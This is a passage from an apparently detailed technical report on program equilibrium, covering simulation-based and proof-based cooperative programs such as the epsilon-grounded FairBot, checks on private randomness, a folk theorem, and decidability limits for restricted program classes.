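A player could make the probe harder to recognise, for instance by adding random comments to DefectBot's text. The decoy's author could respond by making the decoy defect against any program that outputs Defect and contains no instruction to read its input. The player could then use a probe that reads its input and defects anyway. For any finite list of probes, there is a decoy that defects against exactly those programs.

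The probe can also be wrong in the other direction, because a program might cooperate with DefectBot but otherwise act like the ε-grounded FairBot. A player who treats this program as an unconditional cooperator and defects gets 1 + 3ε, or 1.3 when ε is 0.1, instead of 3. Few players would have reason to submit such a program, so the decoy is the more serious problem.

Random choices create a further difficulty when a program runs the probe instead of proving what would happen. Suppose we add the probe to the ε-grounded FairBot:

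```
1  with probability ε, output Cooperate and stop
2  run the opponent against DefectBot
3  if it cooperates, output Defect and stop
4  run the opponent against this program and output the result
```

Against DefectBot, this program cooperates with probability ε, at line 1, so it sometimes fails its own test. Let x be the probability that it cooperates with a copy of itself. It cooperates if it stops at line 1, or if the copy passes the probe and the program then copies the copy's cooperation. Therefore x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − ε), barely more than 1/2 for small ε. Reducing ε doesn't help, because it makes false alarms rarer at each level but the chain of nested runs longer.

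Repeating the probe reduces false alarms. If the program runs the probe three times and defects only if the opponent cooperates every time, a false alarm has probability ε³ at each level. With ε at 0.1, two copies of the program then each cooperate 99 percent of the time. The decoy still passes, because it defects against DefectBot in every run.

### Is it worth exploiting CooperateBot?

Oesterheld was not sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is much of a loss. He described to Filan a player who chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. These are the numbered versions from the beginning of this discussion, but the opponent no longer knows which one it will face.

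Suppose the player chooses version k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. An opponent that defects against version k gains 1 if that version comes up. But version k + 1 detects this defection in its trial run and defects in return, so the opponent loses 3 if that version comes up. Version k + 1 comes up 1 − ε times as often as version k, so the opponent benefits from defecting only if 3(1 − ε) is less than 1, which means ε exceeds 2/3. The same limit applies to the ε-grounded FairBot. Version 0 is CooperateBot, but a policy of defecting against CooperateBot would lower the opponent's average payoff.

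How much this argument should worry a player depends on who might have written the opponent. Oesterheld would suspect something of the kind if CooperateBot came from an expert on program games. In an open tournament, he would try to exploit unconditional cooperators, because he guesses that perhaps 30 percent of entries don't work, while very few players would submit such a hierarchy. He imagined a tournament that gave each program the identity of its opponent's author, so that the program could treat experts and beginners differently.

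Filan worried that this would make programs more complicated. Two programs might judge differently whether they are in a strategic situation, and it is harder for others to prove things about a program that makes such judgements. He also observed that most things an agent encounters, such as his water bottle, are not players, so treating every apparent cooperator as a possible strategist would be wasteful.

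### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Players who write their programs independently may choose different methods, but Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that the ε-grounded FairBot and the main proof-searching programs cooperate with each other. He mostly ignored limits on the length of proofs.

Take a match against DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does. Let A be "DUPOC cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot" and B be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC". As before, □B means that B has a proof:

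```
1  □B → A     DUPOC's rule
2  A → B      the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates at once or copies DUPOC
3  □B → B     from lines 1 and 2
4  B          from line 3, by Löb's theorem
```

Since B has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, either immediately or after running DUPOC. The recursion ends there because DUPOC searches for a proof about its opponent rather than running the opponent.

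CIMCIC, a related program by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this statement follows directly from the opponent's rule, as in line 2, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot can't prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot relaxes this requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 3ε on average, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε.

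To handle random numbers in ordinary arithmetic, Oesterheld supplies them as an infinite string of bits. When ε is 1/8, for example, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately if the first three bits are all 0. PrudentBot only has to check the other seven combinations of three bits to prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability at least 7/8.

If ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of the four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. Players therefore don't have to agree in advance whether to run programs or prove things about them, although a proof-searching program still needs an opponent it can analyse. None of the four cooperates with CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

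### Running two opponents at once

With three players, a natural rule is to cooperate with probability ε, and otherwise to run both other programs and cooperate if they both do. But each program that doesn't cooperate immediately starts two more, so the expected number of runs at depth k is (2(1 − ε))ᵏ, which grows without limit with k if ε is below 1/2.

Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely the process is to end. Let f(t) be the probability that no chain of runs goes deeper than t. A program has depth 0 only if it stops immediately, so f(0) = ε. For t of at least 1, it must either stop immediately or start two runs that each go no deeper than t − 1, so

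f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².

If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). Since f(0) is below this bound, f(t) never exceeds it. With ε at 0.1, the first values are 0.1, 0.109 and 0.1107, and the sequence approaches 1/9. The program therefore runs forever with probability 8/9.

A larger ε weakens the threat. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues use, each cooperator gives every player 1, and each defector keeps 2. A player who always defects gains 1 if the others cooperate, but loses 1 for each of the others who defects in response. Under the rule above, each of them does so with probability 1 − ε, so the expected loss is 2(1 − ε). This deters the player only if it is at least 1, so ε can be at most 1/2. But the expected running time is finite only if ε is greater than 1/2.

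Running just one of the others, chosen at random, solves this particular game. Suppose player 1 defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that player 2 defects as a result. Player 2 runs player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2, and with the same probability runs player 3, who also defects with probability p. So p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains q and loses 2p, so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

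This works because a player who sees any defection can respond by defecting, which punishes everyone. Cooper and colleagues describe another game in which the players must know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can transfer 3 between them or do nothing. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses only 3 of that if player 3 defects in response, so player 1 must also transfer 3 away from player 2 to make the defection unprofitable.

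If player 1 runs only player 3's program and sees it defect, player 3 may only be retaliating against player 2. Fining player 3 would then transfer 3 units to player 2, who provoked the defection. Cooper and colleagues show that no rule for choosing which program to run and which player to fine solves this problem when player 1 can run only one program.

The same limit on runs applies with two players. If each program directly starts more than one run on average, and the programs it runs do the same, they have a positive probability of never halting. So two programs can't both estimate how often the other cooperates by running it 100 times in this way. Cooper and colleagues restore halting by giving all the simulated programs the same random numbers, so that every branch stops at the same depth.

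## Checking whether a program reads its private random numbers

Giving all the simulated programs the same random numbers restores halting, but each program also has private random numbers, which can make a trial run misleading. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program's action depends on its private numbers, so Cooper and colleagues use a one-sided check of whether the program reads them.

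### One shared sequence for every run

The random numbers in both sequences, shared and private, lie between 0 and 1. The program that Cooper and colleagues propose, the correlated ε-grounded πBot, works as follows:

```
1  let T be how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
2  for t = 1 to T:
3     let s be the shared sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
4     run every program, including this one, with s as the shared
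      sequence, and record the actions as step t of the history
5  choose an action from the history, using the rule π
```

The rule π can be any computable strategy for a repeated game. A simple one defects if the history contains a defection and cooperates otherwise. When T is 0 the history is empty, so this rule cooperates.

Take the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with ε at 0.1 and a shared sequence that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81. Players 1 and 2 submit the program above with the simple rule, and player 3 submits a program that always defects. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 2:

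| Step | Shared numbers received | T at this step | History | Actions of players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.81, … | 0 | empty | C, C, D |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.04, … | 1 | step 1 | D, D, D |
| Real game | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, … | 2 | steps 1 and 2 | D, D, D |

Player 1's program first runs all three programs on the sequence that starts with 0.04. In this run, the programs of players 1 and 2 compute that T is 0 and cooperate immediately. Player 1's program then runs all three on the sequence that starts with 0.35. This time, the programs of players 1 and 2 compute that T is 1, recompute step 1, detect player 3's defection and defect. Player 1's program records both steps and defects in the real game. Player 2's program computes the same history because it starts from the same shared numbers.

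Each nested run receives a sequence with at least one fewer number before the 0.04, so no chain of runs goes deeper than T. The programs also halt if their players chose different values of ε, because every chain ends by the time a number below the smallest ε reaches the front.

A program can't tell from its input whether it is in the real game. The sequence 0.35, 0.04, … could be the whole shared sequence in a game where T is 1. At any step, a program is in the real game with probability ε and at an earlier step with probability 1 − ε. Its first defection is therefore (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to happen at an earlier step, where the others respond to it, as in the real game, where it is too late for them to respond. If ε is 0.1, it is nine times as likely.

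Player 1 can also tell from the full history who defected first, which it could not do by running only one program in the game with fines. Suppose player 1 fines the first defector and players 2 and 3 defect after any defection. Player 2 gains 5 if its first defection falls in the real game, but loses at least 1 if it falls in the past, because it then gets at most 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 6. Player 2 doesn't benefit from defecting if (1 − ε)/ε is at least 5, so ε can be at most 1/6.

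### How private numbers spoil the history

Suppose player 3's program defects if its first private number is below 1/2 and otherwise cooperates. The programs of players 1 and 2 have no access to player 3's private numbers, so each must use its own when it runs player 3's program. If player 1's first private number is 0.3 and player 2's is 0.8, player 1's history shows player 3 defecting and player 2's shows player 3 cooperating. Player 1 then punishes player 3 and player 2 doesn't. Player 3's action in the real game depends on player 3's own first private number.

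The simulated players' actions would also match more often than the real players' actions. If players 2 and 3 both submit this program, player 1 gives both simulated copies the same private number, so they always both cooperate or both defect. In the real game, players 2 and 3 draw separate numbers and take the same action only half the time.

Running each program with zeros in place of its private numbers would give everybody the same history, but that history could be misleading. For example, a program could cooperate when its first private number is exactly 0 and defect otherwise. The history would then show cooperation throughout, although the program would almost certainly defect in the real game. To be usable, a history must show the players when a trial run may not predict the real action.

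### The marker

Cooper and colleagues write *apply* for the operation that runs a program on given inputs and returns its output. Line 4 of their program uses a variant, *apply\**, which also checks whether the run reads the private sequence. If it does, *apply\** discards the program's action and returns a marker, which is R₃ for player 3's program. Otherwise it returns the action. In the example above, players 1 and 2 both record R₃ at every step, whatever their own private numbers are, so their histories agree again. The rule π can treat the marker as a defection.

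A run reads the private sequence when it uses the contents of a memory location that holds a private number, for instance by loading, comparing or adding the number. An interpreter that executes the program one instruction at a time can detect this. It could return the marker at the first such instruction, without finishing the run.

Passing the sequence on to another program doesn't count as reading it. Cooper and colleagues assume that the program passes only a pointer, the address where the sequence begins, which doesn't depend on the numbers stored there. Without this exception the history would be useless, because from step 2 onwards every correlated ε-grounded πBot runs the others and hands them a private sequence, so each would get a marker just for working out the past.

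What happens inside a nested run depends on the kind of call. Suppose player 1 uses apply\* to run player 2's program, which in turn runs player 3's program, and player 3's program reads the private sequence:

| How player 2's program runs player 3's | What player 2's program receives | What player 1 records for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| apply | player 3's action | R₂ |
| apply\* | R₃ | player 2's action |

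The table assumes that player 2's program reads no private number itself. With an ordinary call, player 2's program receives an action that may depend on private numbers, so player 1 has to record a marker for player 2 as well. With apply\*, it receives only the information that player 3's program read a private number, so it can punish player 3 without getting a marker itself.

Oesterheld told Filan that one difficulty is that when a simulated player punishes someone for using private randomness, the player one level above has to recognise this as punishment. It can do so because R₃ appears in the history before player 2's response.

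### An unread sequence can't have affected the action

If apply\* returns an action, that action doesn't depend on the private numbers. To prove this, we fix all the other inputs and first consider a run that makes no further apply\* calls and finishes without reading the private sequence. If we change the private numbers and run the program again, each instruction in turn has the same effect as before, because it uses nothing that has changed. The new run is therefore identical to the old one, so it doesn't read the private sequence either and ends in the same action.

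It follows that the marker doesn't depend on the private numbers either. If a program reads the sequence when it contains one set of numbers, it also reads it when it contains any other set. If it didn't read the second set, it would run the same way with the first and wouldn't read that one either. So with the other inputs fixed, apply\* returns the same result for every private sequence.

Nested apply\* calls don't change this. A run that halts makes finitely many of them, so some are innermost and make no further apply\* calls. We have just shown that their results don't depend on the private numbers. A run that contains only innermost calls therefore gets the same results from them whatever the private numbers are, so the same argument applies to it. Repeating this step outwards covers the whole run.

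The converse is false. The three-line program near the beginning always gets a marker, even though it cooperates whatever private number it reads. A marker therefore doesn't show whether a program's action depends on its private numbers, although a returned action proves that it doesn't.

A player can sometimes show that a program depends on its private random numbers by running it on two different private sequences and getting different actions. Matching actions don't rule out dependence, no matter how many sequences the player tries.

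### A program that neither check can settle

Cooper and colleagues mention Rice's theorem in one sentence and don't work out a case. The usual statement of the theorem again leaves a gap, because this game needs an answer only for programs that halt with probability 1. The derivations below are this report's own and are meant to close that gap.

Treat a private number of at least 1/2 as a 1 and a smaller one as a 0. For any program M that takes no input, consider:

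```
1  read private bits until the first 1, and let n be the number
   of 0s before it
2  run M for n steps
3  if M has halted, output Defect
4  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

This program fails to halt only if every private bit is 0, which has probability 0. It always reads at least one bit, so apply\* always returns the marker. If M never halts, the program cooperates whenever it halts. If M halts after t steps, the program cooperates when n is less than t and defects when n is t or more, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Its action therefore depends on the private bits if and only if M halts. An algorithm that decides whether a program has this kind of dependence would solve the halting problem.

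The earlier proof for halting programs needed an unlimited supply of opponents. This proof works even if the opponents and the shared sequence are fixed, because the supply of private bits is unlimited.

As with dependence on the opponent, a search can confirm that the action depends on the private bits, but no method can confirm independence in every case.

Suppose that, with its other inputs fixed, a program halts on every infinite sequence of private bits, including the one with only 0s. Then a finite search can determine whether its action depends on those bits. We follow the program's run and split it into two branches each time it reads a new bit, one for 0 and one for 1. If the run split infinitely many times, at least one value of the first bit would have infinitely many splits after it. Choosing that value, and then doing the same for each later bit, would give an infinite sequence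 on which the program never stopped reading, contradicting the assumption that it always halts. So there are finitely many branches, and the action depends on the private bits exactly when two branches end in different actions.

A player doesn't need to know in advance that the program always halts, because the search finishes only if the program halts on every sequence. But the search may take a long time, since a program that reads 30 bits can have more than a billion branches.

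The undecidable program is also less of a threat than it seems. If M halts after 50 steps, the program defects with a probability below one in a thousand trillion. For any program that halts with probability 1, a player can approximate the probability of defection to any desired accuracy by following branches until the finished ones cover nearly all the probability. For the program above, the branches for n from 0 to 6 cover more than 99 percent. But no algorithm can determine in general whether the remaining probability of defection is exactly zero.

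If a player accepted an error of 1 percent, an opponent could defect slightly less than 1 percent of the time. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this would gain the opponent at most 0.01, so the programs would be close to an equilibrium but not necessarily in one. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton avoided the calculation in a related construction from 2023. Cooper and colleagues explain that the programs in that construction return the probabilities of the actions instead of a single action, and that other programs can inspect those probabilities directly. The marker requires much less, since programs only have to return an action.

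### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that both players in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma submit the correlated program with the simple rule, and that the rule treats a marker as a defection. If player 2 switches to another program, consider the first step at which apply\* would return anything but Cooperate for that program. If this step is the real game, player 2 gains at most 1, by getting 4 instead of 3. If the step is in the past, player 1 defects in the real game, and player 2 loses at least 2, by getting at most 1 instead of 3. The step is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to be in the past as to be the real game, so player 2 doesn't benefit from switching as long as 2(1 − ε)/ε is at least 1. This holds when ε is at most 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

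The calculation applies both to programs that use private numbers to decide when to defect and to programs that read them for no purpose. If player 2 submits the three-line program, player 1's program cooperates only when T is 0. With ε at 0.1, player 2's average payoff is then 0.3, even though player 2's program always cooperates. Player 2 could raise this to 3 by deleting the line that reads the number. A false alarm therefore greatly reduces a player's payoff, but a player who knows about the check can easily avoid one. No player in this equilibrium reads private numbers, so no false alarms occur.

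Strangers may find the rule harder to adopt. When Oesterheld explained it, Filan objected that it seemed hard to coordinate on, since players might naturally think they could do as they liked with their own random numbers. Oesterheld agreed that this was reasonable and suggested that the right response depends on how much harm private randomness can do. Suppose one player can choose any of 20 resources at random and steal it, and the others can stop the theft only by predicting which one. The others then have good reason to treat any private randomness as suspicious. In games where private randomness gives no advantage, it needn't be punished.

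Some uses of private randomness are also legitimate. Oesterheld gave the example of a player who has to choose a password at step 3. If the player chooses it with the shared random numbers, everyone else can work it out. The threat of punishment in equilibrium could deter the other players from using the password, but a rule π that accepts a marker at step 3 would protect it directly.

Unpredictability can eliminate the benefit of simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a player who can learn another's mixed strategy, the probabilities of the possible actions, but can't predict the action itself. This kind of simulation never helps in games where the simulated player's action can depend on the simulator's. It can help in some other games, including ones where the players can cooperate only if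 they keep some privacy, and a blanket rule against private randomness would suit those games poorly.

### A repeated game with hidden actions

For games in general, Cooper and colleagues translate the program game into a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. This repeated game has two unusual features. All players receive the same random number before they act in each round, and each player may hide an action so that the others see only a marker.

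Each program corresponds to a strategy in this repeated game. The strategy for round 3, for example, is what the program does when T is 2, given the recorded history. The strategy hides its action exactly when the program reads its private sequence. The correspondence requires all players but one to submit correlated ε-grounded πBots with the same ε. The remaining player may submit any program that halts against them with probability 1, so the correspondence covers every deviation that matters for an equilibrium.

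A player's expected payoff in the program game is ε times the player's expected total in the repeated game, because only the last round corresponds to the real game, and each round that takes place is the last with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the repeated game lasts ten rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate then each expect a total of 30 in the repeated game and a tenth of that, 3, in the program game.

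This leads to a folk theorem. Every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff arises, for some small enough ε, in an equilibrium of correlated ε-grounded πBots. The minimax payoff assumes that the punishing players randomise independently, but the agreed payoffs may come from coordinated choices, which Tennenholtz's construction doesn't allow.

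Suppose, for example, that two players want to meet at A or B. If they meet at A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. These payoffs are reversed at B, and both players get 0 if they miss each other. If they randomise independently, they can get equal average payoffs of at most 0.75 each. If they use the same coin toss to choose between A and B, they always meet and average 1.5 each. Both figures exceed the minimax payoff of 2/3, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers 0.75 each, and the theorem for shared randomness also covers 1.5 each.

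The players can use the random length of the history as their coin. They agree on a place for each step, and the value of T determines which step counts. If they alternate, starting with A, they meet at A with probability 1/(2 − ε), or about 53 percent when ε is 0.1. A 1991 result by Eric Maskin and Drew Fudenberg guarantees that, for small enough ε, some other sequence gives exactly the desired average. The average over the remaining steps also stays close to this target at every point in the sequence, so no player ever has reason to abandon the rest of the agreement.

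If a player departs from the agreed sequence, or hides an action, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on. This may require unpredictable random choices, which they make using their private numbers. The history then shows markers for the punishers too, but only after the step at which the first player departed.

The players need not punish a deviator forever. They can still read later steps of the history after someone has randomised privately, so they could return to the agreement once the deviator has lost more than it could have gained. Cooper and colleagues suggest calculating this, when the deviator's actions are hidden, by assuming that each hidden action was the most profitable one available.

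The word "strictly" excludes some games in which private randomness matters most. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't. Each player's minimax payoff is 0 and the payoffs always sum to 0, so the players can't both get more than 0 and the folk theorem doesn't apply. A program that chose its side using only the shared numbers would lose every time to an opponent that ran it on the same numbers and picked the winning side.

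### What the players must agree on

The ε-grounded FairBot works without agreement about random numbers, but the correlated version needs a common source. Filan worried that the world has many public sources of randomness and no obvious rule for choosing one or for turning it into numbers to compare with ε. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the construction. If the players use slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game. If they use different public sequences, each program computes a consistent history of a game that the other programs never simulated.

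Cooper and colleagues sketch a way for the players to create the shared sequence themselves. Each player puts a random string of k bits into the text of their program. The programs combine the strings position by position, writing 1 where the number of 1s is odd and 0 where it is even. They use the result to start a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short random string into a long sequence that looks random. If the others choose their strings uniformly at random, no player can influence the distribution of the combined string. All players must submit at the same time, because a player who saw the other strings first could choose the combined string.

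A weakness of the sketch is that T has a largest possible value, because there are only finitely many strings of k bits. A program that detected it had reached this value could infer that it was in the real game and defect safely. Finding the value would mean working through all the possible sequences, and Cooper and colleagues hope that this takes too much computation when k is large. They leave the idea for future work.

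### Storing results to save time

If the programs carry out every run separately, the number of runs grows exponentially with T. With three players who have the same ε, a program makes three runs when T is 1. When T is 2, it makes three runs for step 1 and three for step 2, and each of the runs for step 2 makes three more, for a total of 15. The general formula is 4ᵀ − 1, which is more than a million when T is 10.

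When ε is 0.1, each additional step of history is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but involves about four times as many runs, so the expected number of runs is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

Almost all of these runs are duplicates. Each step has only three different runs, one for each program, so storing the results reduces the number of runs from 4ᵀ − 1 to 3T. When T is 10, that is 30 runs instead of 1,048,575. When ε is 0.1, T averages 9, so a program needs 27 runs on average. The nested runs must all use the same store, because the duplicates occur in different branches. No program starts the same run twice, so a program that stored only the runs it started itself would save nothing.

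With a shared store, the expected running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε if the rule π runs in time polynomial in the length of the history. If the values of ε differ, the bound uses the smallest one.

### The same question in computer security

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a security property called *non-interference*, which holds when nothing a group of users does changes what outsiders see. For a single program, this means that changing only the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. If the private random numbers are the secret inputs and the action is the public output, non-interference means that the action doesn't depend on the private numbers.

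An exact test for non-interference is impossible for the same reason as before, so security tools also use conservative checks. A common method, covered in Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers's 2003 survey, labels every variable as secret or public before the program runs. A value calculated from a secret is secret, and so is any value the program assigns inside a branch that depends on a secret. The tool rejects a program that might output a secret value. It would reject the three-line program, which uses a private number to choose between two identical outputs. But it would accept a program that copies a private number into a variable, never uses it again and cooperates. apply\* returns a marker for both programs.

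It might seem better for apply\* to track labels during the run and ignore private numbers that a program reads and never uses. The following program shows the danger:

```
1  let a be Cooperate
2  let x be the first private number
3  if x < 1/2, let a be Defect
4  output a
```

If x is 0.7, line 3 changes nothing, and a keeps its public label. A check that tracked only the values assigned during this run would report that the program cooperates independently of its private numbers, even though it defects if x is 0.3. The labelling method avoids this error by examining the branch that the run didn't take. apply\* avoids it by returning the marker as soon as line 3 uses the private number from line 2, or at line 2 if loading the number counts as a read, as it does in Cooper and colleagues' definition.

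A security tool usually has to approve a program for every possible input before anyone runs it. This is harder than monitoring one run, even if the tool checks only whether the program ever reads its private numbers. Some run of the earlier program reaches its last line if and only if M halts. If that line reads a private number, deciding whether any run reads one would also decide whether M halts, so "never reads its private numbers in any run" is undecidable too. A tool can instead reject every program whose text contains an instruction that could read them. But if the language lets a program calculate the address it reads from, the tool has to reject any such instruction that might reach the private sequence, while apply\* can check the actual address during the run.

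The three questions give different answers for four simple programs, each playing against one particular opponent:

| Program | Text contains an instruction that reads a private number | Reads one in this run | Action depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "output Cooperate" | No | No | No |
| Reads a private number only on a line that this run doesn't reach | Yes | No | No |
| Reads a private number, then cooperates whatever it is | Yes | Yes | No |
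| Cooperates if its first private number is below 1/2, otherwise defects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A text check raises false alarms about the second and third programs in the table, while apply\* raises one only about the third. It can be more precise because it doesn't have to approve a program for all inputs. With n players, a correlated ε-grounded πBot needs answers only for the nT different runs that make up its history, which it has to carry out anyway.

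## Limiting which programs may be submitted and what they are told

The rules of a program game can make programs easier to analyse by limiting which programs players may submit, or by giving each program a summary of its opponent's source code instead of the code itself. Tighter limits make more questions about the programs decidable, but leave players fewer ways to make their actions depend on the opponent's program.

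### A finite list of programs

The strictest rule lets players submit only programs from a finite list, all of which halt against one another, like the mutually halting sets that Duclaux and colleagues study. We can run every program on the list against every other and against itself, and record the actions in a table. We can then answer any question about how a program behaves within the game by checking the table.

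Their main list has eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their opponents against simple test programs:

- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its action.
- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

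Each row shows one program's actions, for proof searches with a large enough limit:

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TitForTatBot | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| DBot | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| OBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
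| EBot | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| DUPOC | C | D | C | D? | D | D? | C | D |
| CUPOD | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

A program cooperates with everyone if its row contains only Cs, and its action depends on the opponent if its row contains both letters.

A question can be decidable without anyone knowing the answer. DUPOC's search is finite but far too long to carry out, so Duclaux and colleagues determined the entries by proof instead of running the programs. The two entries with question marks are C if there is a short enough proof that a search failed, but how long such a proof must be is an open problem.

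"Everyone" now means every program on the list. If the list contained only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, every entry would be C, and no program's action would depend on its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues always admit a constant program for each action, so the list always includes DefectBot, and the other three programs do not all act alike against it.

### Automata and circuits

A finite automaton reads its opponent's text once, one character at a time, and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Each state has an action, and the automaton takes the action of the state it finishes in. Its action depends on the opponent if it can reach both a cooperating state and a defecting state. Every reachable state of an automaton with s states can be reached by reading fewer than s characters, so we can check this by running the automaton on every text shorter than s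 characters. If only some texts are admissible and a second automaton with t states recognises them, we can do the same check by following both automata together through at most st pairs of states.

Unlike CliqueBot, no automaton can accept its own text and reject all others. An automaton that accepts exactly one text of L characters needs more than L states, because it has to keep track of how much it has read. But if that text were its own, the text would have to describe every state, so L would be at least the number of states, which is a contradiction.

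Dependence is harder to check when a short description covers a huge number of cases, as in a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that computes an output bit from a fixed number of input bits. Suppose a circuit has an input y and n other inputs. To find out whether the output depends on y, we could compare the outputs for y = 0 and y = 1 under each of the 2ⁿ settings of the other inputs. With n at 100, a computer making a billion comparisons per second would need about 40 trillion years.

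Nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit, and there probably isn't one, because the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Dependence on y is in NP because the evidence can be a single setting of the other bits for which the output changes with y, and a computer can check this by running the circuit once with each value of y.

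The question is as hard as any in NP. Given a logical formula φ with n variables, one can build a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and y is 1. If some setting of the variables makes φ true, the output under that setting equals y; otherwise the output is always 0. A fast test for whether the output depends on y would therefore quickly determine whether any given formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem. Every question in NP can be translated into this problem.

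Independence is again harder to confirm, since no known kind of short evidence would prove it for every circuit. A neural network of fixed size, with fixed-precision inputs and weights, is equivalent to such a circuit, so the same difficulty applies.

A fixed size also limits how much a circuit can read. Describing a circuit with 1,000 two-input gates takes about 20,000 bits, because the description has to give the source of each gate's two inputs. But a circuit with 1,000 such gates and one output can use at most 1,001 input bits. Players limited to circuits of this size would have to work with extracts or summaries of each other's programs.

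### Decision trees with conditions about other players

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, restrict players to decision trees, which can contain conditions about the other players' strategies. They look for *coherent* outcomes, in which each player's action follows from the conditions in that player's own tree. This allows conditions that go beyond comparing texts, without the infinite regress of programs that run each other. If the conditions concern only the other players' actions, n players with two actions each have at most 2ⁿ outcomes to check.

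A pair of trees may have several coherent outcomes or none, the same difficulty that Peters and Szentes found with contracts that refer directly to the other players' actions. Van der Hoek and his co-authors therefore give a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome.

### Languages in which every program halts

A less restrictive rule admits every program in a language in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. These programs can read texts of any length and always halt. But it is still undecidable whether a program's action depends on its opponent, because such loops can run another program for a given number of steps.

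In *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, Matos (2016) compared how hard questions like this one are with and without the restriction. One example is whether a function has exactly one output value. For a program that always halts, this means that its action doesn't depend on the opponent. In the restricted language, the question is exactly as hard as whether a program runs forever, and a search can confirm every no. For arbitrary programs, no search can confirm every yes, because that requires ruling out a second value, and no search can confirm every no, because the program may never output anything.

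Rice's theorem itself fails in the restricted language, because some non-trivial properties of functions become decidable. Hoyrup (2016), in *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions*, describes all of them. ("Subrecursive" refers to restricted classes of functions like this one.) He builds them from two basic kinds:

- The function takes particular values on a finite set of inputs. In a game, this could mean that the program cooperates with opponents 3 and 8.
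- Every finite part of the function can be compressed to some extent.

To make compression precise, we number the programs in the language 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any program and any n, we look for the lowest-numbered program that takes the same actions against the first n opponents. Since all the programs halt, we can find it by trying them in order. A property of the second kind sets a limit on its number for every n. The limit can be any computable function of n that never decreases and grows without bound.

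Suppose the limit is n itself. To decide whether program 1000 has the property, we only need to check the values of n below 1000, because from n = 1000 onwards program 1000 is itself within the limit. Someone who could run the program but didn't know its number could never confirm the property, for the same reason as with Friedberg's property of always-halting programs.

A program's text is enough to confirm that the program has Friedberg's property, but not to decide whether it does. An algorithm can list all the programs in a restricted language, unlike the set of programs that always halt, which no algorithm can list exactly. Hoyrup's earlier note applies the theorem to other such languages, including those for functions computable in polynomial time and functions that Peano arithmetic can prove to be defined everywhere.

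The newly decidable properties are of little use to a player. The compressibility of a program's behaviour doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, and whether the program cooperates with everyone is still undecidable. Hoyrup also points out that finding the lowest-numbered matching program usually requires a more powerful language. The programs in the game therefore generally couldn't apply the test, though someone outside the game could.

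A language in which every program halts also rules out general simulation. Suppose one of its programs could run any program p in the language on any text q and return the action. Then the language would also contain this program:

```
1  run the opponent's program with its own text as its input
2  output the opposite action
```

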